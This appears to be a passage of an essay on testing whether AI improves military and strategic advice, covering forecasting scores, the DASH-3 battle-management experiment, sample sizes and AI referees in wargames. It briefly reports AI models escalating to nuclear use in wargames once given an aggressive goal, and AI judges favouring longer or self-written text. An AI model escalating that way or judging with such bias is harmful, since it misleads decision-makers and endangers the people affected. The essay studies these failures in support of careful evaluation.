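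Advice can also change the event it predicts. If the chief warns that boats will attack the next convoy and the prime minister keeps the tankers in port, there is no attack, and a careless scorer will count her warning as a false alarm. It is also impossible to observe what would have happened if he had chosen the option he turned down.

### What can stand in for the outcome

The staff can break a recommendation into forecasts that can later be checked, such as whether the neighbour will agree by Friday to refuel the frigates. The chief can also forecast what would happen under each option, and the staff can score her forecast for the one the prime minister chooses. These scores will make her look too optimistic even if she is honest, because he tends to choose the options she forecast most favourably.

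Historical cases have known outcomes, but the model may have read about them. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, report that in their Napoleonic wargames, the model playing France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever had happened earlier in the game. They propose starting with the exact historical record and gradually changing it to find when a model stops reciting history. That would be a good check on a model, but once the staff have altered a case, the real outcome no longer shows which advice was right. Crises that ended after the model's training are safer to use, but there are few of them and the human advisers will remember how they ended.

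A wargame produces an outcome within days, and the staff can replay it with a different choice. But the outcome depends on how the game is designed. League and Dawson had AI models play two nuclear powers in a border dispute. The models avoided war until the researchers gave one side the explicit goal of settling the dispute on its own terms. Then the models used nuclear weapons. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and don't claim to know the cause. They also say that most games with human players are too small and too loosely controlled to support firm conclusions, and that players are more willing to act than real governments.

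The US Air Force plans to use AI on both sides of its future wargames. Eliahu Niewood, the official in charge of its studies, admitted that the fog of war "is not something we really know how to incorporate" (Losey, 2026, *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames*). He hopes that simulated commanders will help. Until they do, a game with clean information probably favours an adviser that needs it, which is more likely to be the AI.

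Finally, retired officers and diplomats can rate the advice without knowing who produced it. They can judge the reasoning immediately, including the reasons for rejecting an option. The staff should put every paper into the same format and length and ask the raters to guess which ones involved AI. If they guess well, the ratings aren't blind. Raters can still reward thoroughness that makes no difference, as the reviewers in the Kenyan clinics may have done. To help with this, the staff can plant a flaw in each case, such as a port that closes in wartime, and record which teams point it out in their papers.

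### Three results on the same cases

Whatever they measure, the staff need results for the adviser alone, the AI alone and the two together. They can then compare the joint result with each of the others to see whether the AI improved the adviser's advice and whether she improved the AI's. All three results have to come from the same cases, because otherwise the differences might only reflect how hard the cases were.

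An adviser who works a case twice will remember it the second time. The staff can therefore recruit several advisers and randomly choose which half of the cases each one works with AI, so that every case gets answers both with and without it. To test the AI alone, a clerk with no view on the case gives it the case file and copies out the answer unchanged. Advisers working without AI should keep the colleagues, maps and search tools they normally use, and everyone should have the same amount of time. Before the first case, the staff should write down what they will measure and which results would make them change the arrangement. Otherwise they will be tempted to look for a measure on which the software did well.

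Suppose they do this with 100 forecasting questions that have since resolved, and the average Brier scores (invented here) are 0.22 for the advisers alone, 0.17 for the AI alone and 0.19 for the advisers with the AI. Lower is better, and answering 50 per cent every time would score 0.25. The AI improves the advisers' score by 0.03, which is augmentation, but the team does 0.02 worse than the AI alone, so there is no synergy.

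The staff should first check whether the differences could be due to chance. If the difference between two scores on the same question has a standard deviation of 0.15, the standard error over 100 questions is 0.15/√100 = 0.015. The improvement of 0.03 is twice the standard error, which is fair evidence that the AI helped. The loss of 0.02 is 1.3 times the standard error, and chance would often produce a loss that large. The staff would need about 440 questions to have an 80 per cent probability of detecting a real loss of 0.02.

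The same 100 questions can also show whether the advisers had anything to add. Let *D* be the average squared gap between the unaided forecast and the AI's forecast. If the staff combine the two by formula, giving the unaided forecast weight *w*, the Brier score will be

$$B(w) = 0.22\,w + 0.17\,(1-w) - w(1-w)\,D$$

Giving the adviser's forecast a little weight improves on the AI's forecast alone only if *D* is greater than 0.22 − 0.17 = 0.05, which means the two forecasts typically differ by more than about 22 percentage points. If they typically differ by 30 points, the best weight for the adviser is about 0.22, and the score falls to about 0.166. If they typically differ by 15 points, any weight on the adviser makes the forecast worse.

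The size of that gap determines what to change next. If it is large, the staff should try the formula on new questions, because a weight fitted to the old questions will look better on them than it really is. If it is small, they should pass on the AI's forecast unchanged unless an adviser can name a fact the AI lacked. Either way, the advisers should look for what the questions on which they moved the AI's forecast in the wrong direction have in common. For example, most may concern a foreign leader whom the adviser has met. The test did not cover choosing the options or making the recommendation, so its results are not a reason to let the AI do either.

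### The Nellis experiment

The best-known military comparison of people and AI, the US Air Force's 2025 DASH-3 experiment at Nellis, provides only two of the three results, those for software and for people. Software took under a minute and people took about 19 minutes. Of the best tool's plans, 97 per cent were viable, compared with 48 per cent of people's. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's own account, reports that six companies and one in-house team brought software, and that American, Canadian and British operators took part.

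Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) reports that the organisers deliberately put the human planners under stress and gave them an hour for problems that ranged from planning an airstrike to protecting a disabled Navy ship. Most had trained only for air operations, and one was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Because real performance data are secret, everyone worked from unclassified approximations in about 20 pages of documents. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the project, said that the computer "does not forget", whereas the people often lost track of what they had read.

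The company behind the 97 per cent figure had cleaned up the data for its software, but apparently nobody did this for the operators. The 48 per cent is therefore a poor guide to how well an experienced staff would do with familiar forces and tidy data, but it may be close to what a staff would achieve on the first night of a war nobody had planned for.

Reporting only the best tool's score also overstates how well the machines perform. Suppose seven tools each had an 85 per cent chance of producing a viable plan, and each wrote 30 plans. The highest score among them would average about 93 per cent by chance alone. Henley doesn't give the other tools' scores at Nellis, the number of plans, who judged them, or whether the judges knew which came from a machine. The simulation couldn't fully include weather, so people introduced it by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed.

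Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports that in the previous experiment, DASH-2, AI tools wrote ten plans in about eight seconds while people wrote three in about 16 minutes. Some of the machine plans wouldn't have worked because of subtle errors, such as not choosing the right sensor for the weather. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* reports that the machines were as accurate as people. Both reports can be true, because people write unworkable plans too. The Department's report adds that one change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid plans from 70 to over 90 per cent. A score like 97 per cent therefore applies only to the version of the tool that was tested and the problems prepared for that test.

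Even so, DASH-3 is decent evidence that software can write workable plans much faster than people who are new to the problem, when the data are clean and a plan either works or doesn't. The gap between 48 and 97 per cent is unlikely to be luck, because about a dozen independent plans from each side would usually be enough to reveal a gap that wide. But writing courses of action is only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's scheme for producing a plan that forces can carry out, and Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use.

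The experiment can't show whether AI would improve strategic advice. A valid plan to protect the drifting ship might still be a mistake if the adversary took it for an attack, and the published score doesn't account for that risk.

It also cannot show whether operators using the tools do better than either operators or tools alone, because the Air Force has published no score for operators using them. In *Air Force advances AI tools, thanks in part to Wright-Patt AFRL*, Air Force research psychologist Elizabeth Frost predicted to Dayton Daily News that human-machine teams "will be able to outperform" any person or machine working independently. Such synergy would be hard to achieve here, because a team using a tool that is right 97 per cent of the time can gain at most three percentage points over the tool alone, and it loses accuracy whenever an operator turns a good plan into a bad one.

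Later events haven't filled the gap. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* reports that, after an experiment in May 2026, a captain said his team could complete five or six taskings in the 50 minutes to an hour that one had taken a week earlier. Some of that gain may come from a week's practice, and he was describing speed, not the quality of the advice. ExecutiveGov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* mentions data on operators' workload from a more recent event. Lower workload is useful, but people can also feel less burdened because they have stopped checking the AI's output.

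The Air Force could get the missing result at its next event by giving each problem to operators alone, the tool alone, and operators with the tool. It would also shuffle the plans before showing them to the judges and let experienced planners use the cleaned data.

### How many cases a test needs

Most useful improvements are much smaller than the gap at Nellis, and they take far more cases to detect. Suppose an AI tool raises the share of viable plans from 48 to 60 per cent, which any commander would want. The usual standard is a 5 per cent risk of seeing a difference when there is none, and an 80 per cent chance (called the power of the test) of detecting a real one. With *p*₁ = 0.48, *p*₂ = 0.60 and *p̄* = 0.54 for their average, each group needs

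$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_2-p_1)^2} \approx 270$$

With 50 plans in each group, the test would miss this improvement nearly four times out of five. Testing whether a team can raise a tool's score from 97 to 99 per cent would require about 770 plans in each group, so choosing harder problems would be wiser.

Three groups of 270 plans make 810 in total, and people have to work on 540 of them. If each plan takes an hour, 20 officers would each work 27 hours, which a large headquarters could manage over a few months. The same test couldn't be run on decisions about war, because no country could supply 270 of them.

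The formula also assumes that the plans are independent. If ten officers write 27 plans each, and the results of plans by the same officer have a correlation of 0.1, the 270 plans provide only as much information as 270/(1 + 26 × 0.1) = 75 independent ones. A tool that miscalculates fuel may do so in every plan it writes, so 270 plans from three scenarios could provide even less. The staff should use many scenarios and many officers, and have each officer work both with and without AI so that differences between officers largely cancel out.

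### Using an AI as the judge

Marking 810 plans by hand takes a long time, and AI judges cost little to use. Language models can also referee games in which players may try anything they can describe. *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (2024) shows this with software for running such games.

The US Army War College has tried this in a three-day game about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. Instructors gave a language model both teams' plans and asked it to recommend an outcome, as War Room describes. They gave it no criteria, so it chose its own, such as how well each plan combined different kinds of forces. The instructors decided the results of major battles, and the model worked out the losses. The instructors also corrected details the model made up and sometimes adjusted results so that students would face a particular problem. These changes were good for teaching, but a test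 of advisers needs criteria that stay the same throughout.

In *Thumb on the scale*, Epstein (2026) measured how much the referee matters, using 378 player actions from nine scripted games. In these games, a player states the odds that an action will work, the referee turns them into a target number, and a 20-sided die decides the result. Epstein kept every die roll the same and changed only the referee. In one case, the player claimed a 60 per cent chance and the die showed 10. The action succeeded under the rulebook, but failed when an AI referee that was free to choose its own target set the target at 12.

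When AI judges ruled on the same actions a second time, they changed 3 to 6 per cent of the outcomes if they had to start from the rulebook's number, and 14 to 16 per cent if they set the target freely. A panel of four AI judges reversed 40 of the rulebook's 378 outcomes, but the number of successes rose by only 8 because some reversals turned failures into successes and others did the opposite. Comparing only the success rates would therefore have missed most of the disagreement. One of the exercise's published findings depended on 15 rulings and changed every time a judge ran again.

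The judges' rulings gave little warning of this. None of the panel's 1,511 individual rulings had confidence low enough to count as "not sure", and disagreements within the panel didn't predict which outcomes it would reverse. Epstein had no human referees or correct answers to compare with, so he doesn't say which judge was right. His paper is a preprint that hasn't been peer-reviewed, and the exercise came from his own organisation.

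An inconsistent judge makes a test less sensitive. If two runs of a judge disagree on 15 per cent of plans and the errors are random, each run is wrong about 8 per cent of the time. A real gap of 12 points, between 48 and 60 per cent, then looks like about 10, and each group needs about 390 plans instead of 270 to detect it.

Bias is worse, because extra cases don't remove it. Epstein cites research in which AI judges gave higher ratings to longer answers and to text they had written themselves. In a comparison of advisers with and without AI, both biases would favour the advisers who used it. In a rebuttal also published in War on the Rocks, wargamers at the US Naval War College dispute that using algorithms to decide outcomes makes a game more valid.

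An AI judge can still do the first round of marking if the staff restrict it.

1. They give it a fixed list of things to check, such as whether the frigates have enough fuel, and use a model from a different developer than the one that helped the advisers.
2. They run it twice on every plan and report how often it contradicts itself.
3. Experienced officers mark a random sample without seeing its verdicts. If they disagree with it more often about AI-assisted plans than about the others, people should mark everything.
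4. For each conclusion, they state how many rulings it depends on.

### When to narrow, change or end the AI's role

The staff should apply these rules separately to each task, since a model that forecasts patrols well may write poor options.

| Result | Response |
|---|---|
| The team beats both the adviser alone and the AI alone | Keep the arrangement, and test it again when the model changes |
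| The team beats the adviser but not the AI | Change the procedure, so that she overrules the AI only for a stated reason |
| The team does better on some kinds of case and worse on others | Narrow the AI's role to the kinds on which it helps |
| The team does no better than the adviser | Change how she uses the AI and test once more, then end its role unless it saves time that she needs |
| The team does worse than the adviser | End the AI's role in that task |
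| The adviser grows more confident but no more accurate | Change what the AI shows her, and end its role if that doesn't help |

A small test that finds no difference doesn't show that there is none. Before the test, the staff should decide on the smallest improvement that would justify the cost of the AI. If the results are compatible with an improvement of that size, the staff need more cases before they can conclude that the AI doesn't help. They can suspend a use that seems to be doing harm on weaker evidence, because the adviser can go back to her old method while they investigate.

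A good average score can also hide a rare disaster. Suppose the AI improves most estimates of the coastal state's plans but once leads the whole team to dismiss clear signs of mine-laying. The staff should stop using it for warnings of attack until they know why this happened, even if its average score is excellent. A test without such a failure is only mildly reassuring, since the true rate of grave errors could still be nearly 3 per cent after 100 cases without one.

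Nobody can fairly test the final recommendation on whether to go to war. The chief can still have the AI do supporting work that her staff can check, such as the convoy schedule. But if the prime minister asks whether AI has improved her recommendations, she should say she doesn't know.
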